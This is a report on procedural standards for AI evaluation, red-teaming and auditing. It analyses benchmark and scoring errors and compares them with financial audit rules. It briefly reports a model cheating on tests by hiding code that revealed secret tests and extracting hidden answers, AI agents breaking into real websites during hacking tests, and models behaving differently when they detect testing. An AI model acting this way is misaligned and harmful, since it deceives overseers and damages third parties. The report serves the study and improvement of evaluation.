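# Procedural standards for AI evaluators, red-teamers and auditors

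## What AI evaluators, red-teamers and auditors do, and what reviewing their work requires

AI evaluators investigate what an AI system can do, how it behaves, and whether the company behind it follows the safety practices it claims to follow. Testers typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse the responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes. Companies use the results to decide whether to release a model, hold it back or make it refuse certain requests, and lawmakers have begun to rely on them too. But someone who sees only the published result usually cannot tell whether the testers did their work well.

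Accountants, medical researchers, forensic laboratories and the people whom companies hire to break into their own networks have all faced some version of this problem. They all responded partly by adopting procedural standards, which are rules for planning, doing, recording and checking the work. Supporters of such rules for AI testing hope for two benefits, each of which needs its own evidence.

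### The three roles and who pays for them

An evaluator measures what an AI system can do or how it behaves. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, evaluated OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. According to a disclosure quoted by NPR, SecureBio had agreed with OpenAI on five business days for the assessment and reduced its scope, but ended up with four days.

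A red-teamer attacks an AI system, with permission, to find failures. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, published one such exercise in October 2026. One of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks stress-testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour and found several new vulnerabilities.

An auditor judges a developer's system, claims or practices against stated criteria. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, has agreed to put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to check four claims. The claims, reprinted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are that training gave the models no incentive for subversion, that strong tests and red-teaming do not bring subversion out, that models have not attempted it during internal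 use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Apollo does not call this an audit, but its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes this design, in which evaluators verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, and borrows many of its principles from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries.

Evaluating, red-teaming and auditing are kinds of work more than separate professions, and one organization may do all three. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, published its red-team exercise in October, and reviewed two sections of Anthropic's risk report in October and November, which is close to auditing. Apollo cannot settle the second of its four claims without both evaluating and red-teaming. The companies' terms also blur the distinctions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party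 assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety, which covers the work of both evaluators and auditors.

Funding for evaluators comes from several sources. Some testers work for developers and others for governments. The UK's institute, AISI (2026), lists a network of public institutes in nine countries and the European Union. METR is funded by donations and raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it gets free use of their products and acknowledges that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. The nonprofit research lab Transluce accepts no fee for its six-week pilot at OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs, devices and desk space, according to the lab's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Anthropic, by contrast, pays the consultancy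 Accenture directly for its embedded evaluators, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that lobbies for independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In September, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a lab that studies the internals of models. Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry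 it won't be enough* (2026) thought the terms fell well short of Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had similarly described its assessment of four developers as a process with "no established template", and *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, had described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Evaluators were acquiring legal standing before anyone had agreed on what counts as doing the job properly. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that California passed one law on standards for the organisations that employ evaluators and another that creates a register of evaluators, and that nearly 30 countries supported a statement calling for independent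 evaluations.

### The seven stages of the work

An evaluation has seven stages: define the question, choose or build the test, set the protocol, run the test, score the results, analyse the scores, and report the findings. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could break into company websites without human help. Defining the question takes some care, because finding out whether the model could ever do this requires a different test from finding out whether it could do it reliably and cheaply.

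The evaluators then choose or build the test, such as fifty practice websites with one planted flaw each. The test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what its users claim it measures. If all fifty flaws come from well-known textbooks, a high score may reflect memorized material, and the model might fail on a real website with an unfamiliar flaw. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently, in which case the score reflects their behavior during tests rather than in ordinary use.

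The protocol is the full set of operating choices: the items, prompts, tools, number of attempts and scoring rules. Many of these choices concern elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. For example, a model that fails without a web browser may succeed with one. A model that breaks into a site has shown it can break into that site, but if it fails, either it lacks the ability or the evaluators did not try hard enough, and reviewers can't tell which from the score alone.

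To run the test, evaluators carry out the attempts and keep the logs. Scoring is easy if each practice site holds a secret file and they only need to check whether the model retrieved it. It is much harder when the output is free text, since two answers can mean the same thing in different words. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, notes that another language model often marks the answers in automated evaluations. That model can misread an answer too. The evaluators then draw a conclusion from the scores and estimate how much chance could have affected them. Finally, they report what they found, how they found it and what they could not check.

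Red-team exercises and audits go through the same stages with different contents:

| Stage | Evaluation | Red-team exercise | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the question | Which ability or behaviour, and for what decision? | Which failures count, and in which system? | Which claim or practice, and against which criteria? |
| Choose or build the test | Pick or write tasks | Pick targets and lines of attack | Pick evidence that could confirm or refute the claim |
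| Set the protocol | Fix prompts, tools, attempts and scoring rules | Agree on rules of engagement: what attackers may touch, how, when, and how to stop | Agree on which files, staff and systems to examine, and how many |
| Run it | Run the tasks and keep logs | Attack, and log each attempt | Read files, interview staff, repeat the developer's tests |
| Score it | Mark each attempt | Decide which attacks worked and how serious they are | Compare each piece of evidence with the criteria |
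| Analyse the scores | Turn marks into an estimate with its uncertainty | Look for common causes, and for ground the attackers never covered | Weigh the evidence together, gaps included |
| Report | Give result, method and limits | Tell the developer, then others once a fix is in place | Give a judgement on each claim, with its limits |

These stages fit red-teaming least well, because red-teamers change their plans as they learn and so repeat the middle stages many times. OpenAI's agreement with METR allows for this by letting METR set its own priorities and iterate on its searches and experiments within an agreed scope. Requiring the team to fix its whole protocol in advance would work well for a fifty-website test but would severely hamper red-teaming, where reviewers have to rely mostly on a good log of what the team tried and why.

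### Procedural standards and other kinds of rule

A procedural standard is a rule about how people must plan, do, record or check their work, whatever result they reach. Two examples are "Keep a transcript of every run" and "Write down the scoring rule before looking at any output."

Three other kinds of rule often appear in the same documents. Competence rules restrict who may do the work, for example to people with a certificate or some years of experience. Independence rules govern the ties between the tester and the client, such as ownership, fees and job offers. Required results apply to the AI system being tested. For example, a regulator might require a model to refuse 99 out of 100 dangerous requests. Whether the model meets that target does not indicate how well the evaluation was done.

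The difference shows in the best-known demand that evaluators made in 2026, the open letter AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed. It has five conditions. One of them, transparency about methods and findings, is partly procedural. The rest concern independence, a range of evaluators and viewpoints, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of highly privileged employees. These are sensible things to ask for, but an embedded team could enjoy all of them and still use a broken scoring script. Equally, somebody on the developer's payroll can follow a procedural standard to the letter. (Whether the evaluators' own conflict-of-interest rules secure independence is a separate dispute, and Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, thinks they do not.)

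One practical argument for giving procedure some priority is that procedural rules, unlike strict credentials, don't disqualify anyone. In an earlier report on AI accountability, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) observed that strict credentials could artificially limit the number of evaluators, and that demand for people who are both qualified and rigorously independent could outstrip supply. This concern has some force in a field of a few dozen organisations. NTIA also wrote that, with or without credentials, transparency about audit methods and goals "may be the most important check on quality". Procedural rules do take time to follow, however, and a team with four business days has little to spare.

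Some rules fall into more than one category. For example, a standard might require a second qualified person, from outside the team, to check the work before the report goes out. That rule prescribes a step, but the step is of little use unless the reviewer is competent and free to object.

### Two claims about what the rules achieve

Work is reviewable when a competent person who took no part in it can use its records to follow it and test its conclusions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), similarly asks evaluators to provide enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use their results. Testing a conclusion takes more than understanding it, so the reviewer needs the transcripts, the scoring rule and the discarded runs, or at least enough of them to recompute the result.

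How much of an evaluator's work can be reviewed also depends on who is reviewing it. Under Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The few members of that committee may therefore be able to review work that is largely closed to everyone else.

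A quality failure is a defect in the evaluator's own work that makes a finding wrong, misleading or unsupported, or that causes harm during testing. A dangerous model or a short deadline is not itself a quality failure. If SecureBio reports plainly what it could not examine in four days, it has done nothing wrong, but a team in that position that declared a model safe would commit a quality failure because the evidence would not support the claim. Harm during testing includes cases like the 2026 incidents in which AI agents attacked real business and government websites during tests of their hacking ability. Poor containment by whoever ran such a test is a quality failure even when the score is accurate.

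Supporters of procedural standards tend to claim both that rules for each stage make the work reviewable (Claim A) and that they reduce quality failures (Claim B). A hypothetical case shows that one claim can be true without the other.

Suppose a model breaks into any one of the fifty practice websites on 20 percent of attempts, and each attempt is independent. An evaluator called North allows one attempt per site, and the model gets into ten of the fifty. North reports that the model fails four times out of five and so poses little danger to sites like these. North publishes everything, including the plan, prompts, transcripts and scoring script, but its conclusion is wrong because an attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent.

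A second evaluator, South, allows ten attempts per site. The model gets into 45 of the 50 sites, and South correctly reports that a patient attacker would succeed against most such sites. But South's staff overwrote the prompts, deleted the transcripts and kept only the total, so South cannot show that its conclusion is right. A reviewer cannot rule out that the staff gave the model hints or counted near misses as successes.

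A rule that evaluators must keep their records would have prevented South's problem but not North's, since North kept them all. North needed a rule such as "match the number of attempts to the attacker you have in mind". Rules like that work only if somebody knows enough to write them and somebody else applies them with judgement.

North's records could still reduce errors indirectly, if a competent reader finds the mistake in time. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists urges evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work. But Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems are capable of, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. A reviewer who starts after that will probably find North's error when the model is already public. Keeping records could also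 make the testing worse, because evaluators might fill in every form and think less about the test. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations which do an assessment simply to meet a legal requirement are more likely to do the minimum.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a real case in which investigators partly disclosed a weakness in their work but did not fix it. The three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They admitted in their report that such agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident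 or missing key details. The admission is to their credit, and it gives readers reason to discount some of the findings, but readers can't tell from it which ones.

Claim A is fairly easy to test by giving the files to a competent stranger and seeing whether that person can reconstruct the result. Claim B is much harder to test, because counting quality failures requires knowing the right answer, or at least recognising a wrong one. Good records also make mistakes easier to find, so a field that adopts strict record-keeping may well see its count of known errors rise while the true number falls. Researchers have already found many errors in published AI tests where somebody had left enough of a record to check.

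## Errors found in AI evaluations and the stage where each arose

During 2026, OpenAI, METR and the research organisation Epoch AI each published corrections to well-known AI test results. Most of the errors arose in building the test, and the rest in setting the protocol, scoring the results, analysing the scores or reporting them. Nearly all the known cases come from organisations that rechecked tests they had made, run or recommended. These cases are good evidence of where errors can arise, but not of how common errors are among organisations that haven't rechecked their tests.

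### Faulty test items in SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed method of scoring. SWE-bench, from 2023, measures whether a model can fix real software. Each problem starts from a bug report that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 public Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix. A computer then checks the model's fix by running the tests that came with the programmers' fix. The model never sees these tests, and it solves the problem only if they all pass.

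OpenAI had already tried to remove unfair problems from SWE-bench in 2024. It had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which developers then adopted as a standard measure of progress.

By early 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they flagged. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 percent).

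The most common fault, found in 35.5 percent of the audited problems, was a test that a correct repair could pass only if it was written in one specific way. The tests for a problem from the pylint project import a function named "get_annotation". The problem description doesn't mention that name, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered features that the description left out. One problem from the mathematics library SymPy came from a change that fixed three separate issues, but the description mentions only one. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1 percent had various other faults.

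OpenAI also found an error that raised scores. The benchmark's problems come from public code, which many developers use as training data, so models may have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 spend 15 turns per problem trying to draw memorized material out of three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Because scores on this benchmark include both undeserved failures and undeserved passes, adding a fixed number of points cannot correct them.

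Both errors arose at the second stage, choosing or building the test. The scoring worked as intended, since the computer ran the tests and counted the passes correctly.

It is less obvious which check would have caught the faulty tests, because OpenAI had already paid for more than 5,000 reviews, three for each of 1,699 problems, and at least 82 bad problems still got through. The 2026 audit used twice as many reviewers per problem and, probably more importantly, had them examine problems that o3, a strong model, kept failing. OpenAI could not have used those failures as a guide, because it released the set in August 2024, months before it announced o3. But it could have given each description to an engineer who had never seen the original repair, then run the hidden tests on the engineer's version. That would have exposed the pylint problem, though writing a repair takes much longer than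 reading one.

### The replacement, SWE-bench Pro

In February OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, moved its public dashboard to the same benchmark, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* promised "a clearer signal of advanced coding capabilities". In July OpenAI withdrew its advice, estimating that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken.

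OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the company reached that figure. An automated filter read the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code several times, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 tasks were broken. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken. The reviews differed most over tests too weak to reject an incomplete repair. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks in the benchmark, compared with 4.1 percent in the agent review.

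The best models' scores on the 731 tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. A score of 80.3 percent means about 587 tasks passed, but even the lower count of broken tasks leaves only 531 sound ones. So the top model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 if the engineers are right. Weak tests may account for some of these passes, and copying may account for others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Allowing the copying was an error in the third stage, setting the protocol, because whoever set up the test left the answers within the models' reach.

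Reviewing a small random sample of tasks would have been enough to stop OpenAI from recommending SWE-bench Pro. In February OpenAI had tested the benchmark for memorized answers and found fewer than in the older set, but it audited the tasks only later. Suppose it had first drawn 20 tasks at random and had five engineers review each. If 30 percent of tasks are broken, the chance that all 20 are sound is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand, and the engineers should expect to find about six broken ones. This would have taken 100 reviews, compared with the 1,430 in the engineers' review of the flagged tasks. Repairing the benchmark would still have required more than a small sample.

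### Errors in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, which expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that produces its answer, and it gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI added a notice to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* saying that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. Human reviewers then went through the set. A month later, Epoch released a corrected version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed, together 42 percent of the original 350. These errors also arose at the second stage.

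*FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that scores rose across the board after the correction, while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. If this is right, the old scores were mostly reliable for deciding which model was better at mathematics, but they understated how much advanced mathematics a model could do. Underestimating a model is more worrying than overestimating it for anyone trying to notice a dangerous ability early.

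Checking one of these problems properly means solving it again without looking at the stored answer. At five hours per problem, solving all 350 again would take 1,750 hours of specialists' time, and the real figure would be higher because some problems take days. Few mathematicians can do this work, and a specialist in number theory may be of little help with a problem in algebraic geometry. AI assistance has greatly reduced the work of a first pass, but only because models have become good enough at mathematics to find errors in the experts' problems.

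Secrecy also limited who could find the errors. Epoch has published only twelve FrontierMath problems, which helps keep the rest out of training data but means that an independent mathematician who doubted a score could check only those twelve. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to part of it. SWE-bench's problems are public, so anyone can inspect them, but models can also memorize them. Requiring evaluators to publish their test items would have made FrontierMath easier to review but would probably have ruined it as a test.

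### The scoring dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures a model's "time horizon". It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to the model, and estimates the length of task at which the model would succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take skilled people two hours, though the model usually works much faster.

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed details of the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

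The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can measure |

None of these treatments is clearly right. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes the model could not have done the task honestly, but the run shows only that it didn't. Counting the run as a success gives the model credit for finding a loophole. Discarding Sol's cheating runs left METR with no usable data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate has an upper limit of more than five years of full-time work.

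This was more a dispute about the scoring stage than an error in it. METR followed its standard rule, then published the other results and warned that none of the three was a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out that a reader who saw only the first number would have placed Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. METR still reached the reassuring conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other models, but it based this on the general trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it and that METR had not measured itself.

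Writing the scoring rule down in advance prevents evaluators from choosing the number they like best, but it does not make that number informative. Publishing the result under each defensible rule gives readers more information, and it takes almost no extra work once somebody has marked the cheating runs, which is the laborious part. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes about 1,000 runs per evaluation, which staff search for cheating both by hand and with automated tools before several people review the suspicious ones. The whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. An evaluator with four days might not have found the cheating, and so might not have known that the result depended on how those runs were scored.

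Some of the errors arose earlier, in the protocol. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, and a sealed test environment would have left Sol fewer loopholes to exploit. But finding loopholes before a strong model does takes specialist skill, and evaluators cannot count on finding them all.

### METR's mistake in fitting the curve

METR made a plain error at the analysis stage, which it corrected on 3 March 2026. To turn scores into a time horizon, it assumes that the chance of success falls with the length of the task according to this formula:

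P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50 percent time horizon and β is the steepness of the fall. METR meant to choose the h and β that best fit each model's results, but the code also subtracted a penalty that grew with the square of β, as Alexander Barry explained in a note METR (2026) published later that month. The penalty made every fitted curve too shallow.

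Suppose a model succeeds on 80 percent of two-hour tasks. If β is 1, the formula puts its horizon at 8 hours. If the penalty lowers β to 0.9 and the curve still passes through the same point, the horizon rises to 9.3 hours. Strong models have horizons near the long end of METR's task set, so few longer tasks constrain their curves. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

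That error is small compared with the uncertainty METR had already admitted. In January, one of its researchers wrote in METR (2026), which discusses the measure's limits, of having "no idea" whether the true horizon of a recent Claude model was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. But the penalty tended to lengthen the horizons of strong models and shorten those of weak ones, so it would have made progress over time look faster than it was. The many readers who cared about the trend could not assume that the error averaged out.

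Barry does not say who noticed the mistake. It could have been an outsider, because METR publishes its analysis code and data, and outsiders do use them. For example, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* applies a different statistical model to the same data and concludes that four different shapes of growth fit it equally well. Publishing the code and data did not keep the mistake out of METR's published results.

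METR could have caught the error beforehand by running the fitting code on made-up results for a hypothetical model with a known horizon and checking whether the code returned that horizon. Alternatively, a second analyst could have written the fitting code from scratch using the published formula. Either check would probably take a few days at most and require knowledge of statistics, but not of software engineering or AI.

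Barry's other findings would have remained after both checks. When he altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. This happened because the occasional failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve. Using only METR's private tasks cut the same model's horizon by 40 percent, to just over seven hours. Both numbers reflect reasonable choices about how to analyse a limited set of tasks rather than coding mistakes, and two of these choices moved the result more than the actual error did.

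### Scores that change meaning between releases

Developers have also changed how they produce their scores between releases. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 problems and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4 it used all 500 and dropped the tool. It averaged five attempts at each problem for Claude Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.6 it averaged 25 and switched on the model's extended reasoning, and for Opus 4.7 it went back to five. OpenAI used a subset of 477 problems from o3-mini onwards and averaged four attempts, while Google averaged ten for Gemini 3. The companies disclose these details in their release documents, but many people see only the headline scores side by side.

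The number of attempts is the most visible of these changes but probably not the most harmful. Averaging more attempts makes a score steadier without raising it. If a model has an independent 80 percent chance of solving each of 500 problems, its score on a single pass has a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. Averaging five passes reduces that to 0.8, and 25 passes to less than 0.4. Leaving out problems can matter more. A model that solves 80 percent of 477 problems, and would have failed the other 23, scores only 76.3 percent on the full set. Changes to tools and reasoning can matter even more. More attempts raise a score when, instead of averaging, the developer counts a problem as solved after any one success, which is how the hypothetical model in the previous section went from 20 percent to 89.

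These errors arise at the reporting stage, when a company puts results that aren't comparable in the same chart. Printing the number of problems and attempts, the tools and the reasoning settings beside each score requires no new runs. Retesting the older model under the new settings is better, but five attempts at 500 problems means 2,500 more runs. METR (2026) offers a partial model for labeling scores. When it enlarged its task set in January, it released the new estimates under a new version number, and it has kept the old series available beside them.

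### What a written procedure would have exposed

A clerk with a checklist could have caught the changes in developers' settings, and a statistician following a written routine could have caught METR's penalty term. The case that procedural standards reduce quality failures looks strong for these errors, because the checks take little effort, don't depend on what is being tested, and only need to be assigned to someone.

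Faulty test items are harder to prevent with rules. A procedure can require a review, but only an engineer can tell that a valid repair would fail the pylint test, and only a mathematician in the right field can confirm that a FrontierMath problem is wrong. Experts reviewed both benchmarks before release, so both would have complied with a rule that qualified people vet every item, even though 42 percent of the problems in one of them had errors.

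A better standard would also specify when to audit a benchmark again. It could require a new audit of the failed problems whenever the top score passes some level, such as 60 percent. When the best model solves 20 percent of SWE-bench Verified, 400 problems remain unsolved, and 82 faulty ones among them make little difference. At 80.9 percent, only about 96 remain, and faulty problems could account for most of them. Faults that were tolerable in 2024 had made the benchmark nearly useless by 2026, although the benchmark itself had not changed. The new audit would still need experts, but they would have far fewer problems to check and could use a strong model's failed attempts to check them.

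## How financial audits are documented, reviewed and inspected

Financial auditors work under unusually detailed procedural standards, and regulators have inspected their files for more than two decades. An audit is an independent check on a company's accounts that ends in an opinion on whether they fairly present its finances. Investors who will never see the company's books rely on that opinion.

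In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for audits of listed companies, inspects the audit firms and penalises violations. Congress created it in 2002 after the collapse of Enron and other companies, according to the law firm Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, oversees the PCAOB and must approve its standards.

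These rules make audits much easier to review (Claim A). The evidence that they also make auditors' opinions more accurate (Claim B) is weaker, and the best of it concerns outside inspection rather than record-keeping alone.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose an audit firm is considering whether to take on a new client, Alder, which makes garden machinery. Before accepting, the firm checks that it is independent of Alder and has staff who understand the business. Under the PCAOB's documentation standard, *AS 1215*, the firm may keep its records of these checks in a central store, but its file on Alder must refer to them.

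Next, the team plans the work. It decides how large an error must be to matter to investors, say $1 million, and where such errors are most likely. Alder's managers earn bonuses for reaching an annual sales target, so they might be tempted to count some of January's sales in December. The file must list each risk of this kind, the team's assessment of it and the tests that address it. The PCAOB's *AS 2101*, the standard on planning, treats planning as a process that continues until the audit ends. The team can therefore change its tests as it learns more, provided it documents any significant change in its view of the risks and what it did in response. Red-teamers could adopt this rule much more easily than one that fixes their whole protocol in advance.

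The team then tests December's 8,000 sales invoices by taking every 40th one, starting with number 452, and comparing its date with the shipping records. Under AS 1215, the team can identify the sample by its starting number and interval instead of copying all 200 or so invoices into the file, because anyone can use those two numbers to pull the same invoices. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when.

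Suppose four of the 200 invoices are for machines that left the warehouse in January. If the sample is typical, about 160 of the month's invoices have the same fault. Alder's managers blame a temporary clerk. The team checks the clerk's other invoices, accepts the explanation and concludes that the sales figure is sound. It must still keep the evidence against that conclusion, and record the extra checks and any disagreement within the team. A junior member who thinks the managers moved the sales deliberately should document that view, even if the partner in charge overrules it.

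An equivalent rule would require AI evaluators to keep the runs and staff objections that count against their published result. METR voluntarily did something similar when it published estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol that were far from its headline figure.

At the end of an audit, the team gathers every significant finding into one document so that reviewers don't have to search the whole file. The partner and other supervisors must finish their reviews before the firm releases its opinion. The firm then has 14 days to assemble the final file, down from 45 under the older rule, according to the SEC. It must keep the file for seven years. After the 14-day deadline, staff may add to the file if they record the date, their name and the reason, but they may not delete anything.

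### The experienced stranger

The PCAOB's *AS 1215* also sets a general test for audit records. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to understand from the records what the team did, when and how extensively it did it, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. An appendix to the standard traces this test to the US government's auditing standards.

To count as "experienced", the stranger must understand auditing and have studied both the company's industry and the accounting problems that arise in it. The corresponding reader of a biological evaluation would need to know both AI testing and biology, and few people do. The test doesn't require the file to be public. Shareholders in Alder read the opinion, while the working papers behind it go to supervisors, inspectors and sometimes the next auditor. So an audit can be reviewed in detail even though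 very few of the people who rely on it can see the working papers. Transluce's complete findings about OpenAI similarly go to a small committee.

Under this rule, if the file does not show that the team did a test, the auditors must produce other persuasive evidence that they did, and an oral explanation alone is not enough. A team that did good work can therefore fail because it kept poor records, as would South, the hypothetical evaluator that reached the right answer and then deleted its transcripts. North would satisfy the documentation rule despite its wrong conclusion, so somebody would still have to read the file to find the mistake.

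Auditors can also tamper with a file before anyone reads it. In April 2016, PCAOB staff issued an alert about improper changes to audit documents in connection with inspections and investigations, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2016 Audit Cycle* (2016). AI evaluators have an advantage here, because software can record every run as it happens and store a copy where the team can't alter or delete it, whereas people write up much more of an audit file afterwards. Someone would still have to write down why the evaluators chose a test or discarded a run, since automatic logs don't include those reasons.

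### Review before the opinion goes out

A second qualified person must approve the audit before the firm can release its opinion. The PCAOB's *AS 1220* calls this an engagement quality review. The reviewer must know enough to have led the audit and must be independent of the client. Reviewers can come from outside the firm, but those from inside must be partners or hold an equivalent position. In general, nobody who led either of the previous two audits of the same client can be the reviewer, which makes reviewers less likely to assess their own earlier judgements.

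The reviewer talks to the team and reads documents, concentrating on the decisions that required the most judgement. In Alder's case, these would include the $1 million threshold, the risk that managers shifted sales and the decision to accept their explanation. The reviewer must withhold approval if they learn that the team lacked sufficient evidence, reached the wrong overall conclusion, wrote an inappropriate report or was not independent of the client. The reviewer also records the review clearly enough for an experienced auditor who had no part in the audit to follow it.

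This arrangement takes little work because the reviewer does not repeat the audit, but for the same reason the reviewer can miss errors. If the team had drawn a sample with no misdated invoices, the reviewer would have seen a sensible test with a clean result. Similarly, a reviewer who read only METR's description of its time-horizon method would probably have missed the unwanted penalty term, because the description was correct and the error was in the code.

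The PCAOB staff study *Engagement Quality Review* reports that after AS 1220 took effect, reviewers became involved earlier and spent more time on their reviews, although the extra hours were very small compared with the total for an audit. The staff found some evidence that audit quality improved, using inspection and enforcement records, outside data and public comments, but stated that their analysis provides no causal evidence about the rule. AS 1220 covered every audit under PCAOB rules, so the staff had no similar audits without the requirement for comparison. If AI evaluators adopted engagement quality reviews, they could learn more about the effects by phasing them in, with a random half of evaluations getting a reviewer in the first year.

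### Quality control across the whole firm

AS 1215 and AS 1220 apply to individual audits. A third standard, QC 1000, covers the firm's system for doing audits consistently well, including how it trains staff, assigns them and responds to mistakes. Firms must evaluate this system every year and report the result to the PCAOB. If an AI evaluator with such a system found a broken scoring script, it would be expected to check whether other evaluations had used it.

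QC 1000 takes effect on 15 December 2026, a year later than the PCAOB had planned. The board weakened the standard in September. Under the amended standard, a firm that finds a fault in one audit has to look for similar faults in others only if the fault left, or could leave, an opinion without enough evidence or with the wrong overall conclusion (PCAOB, 2026). The SEC approved the changes on 2 November (Bramwell, 2026).

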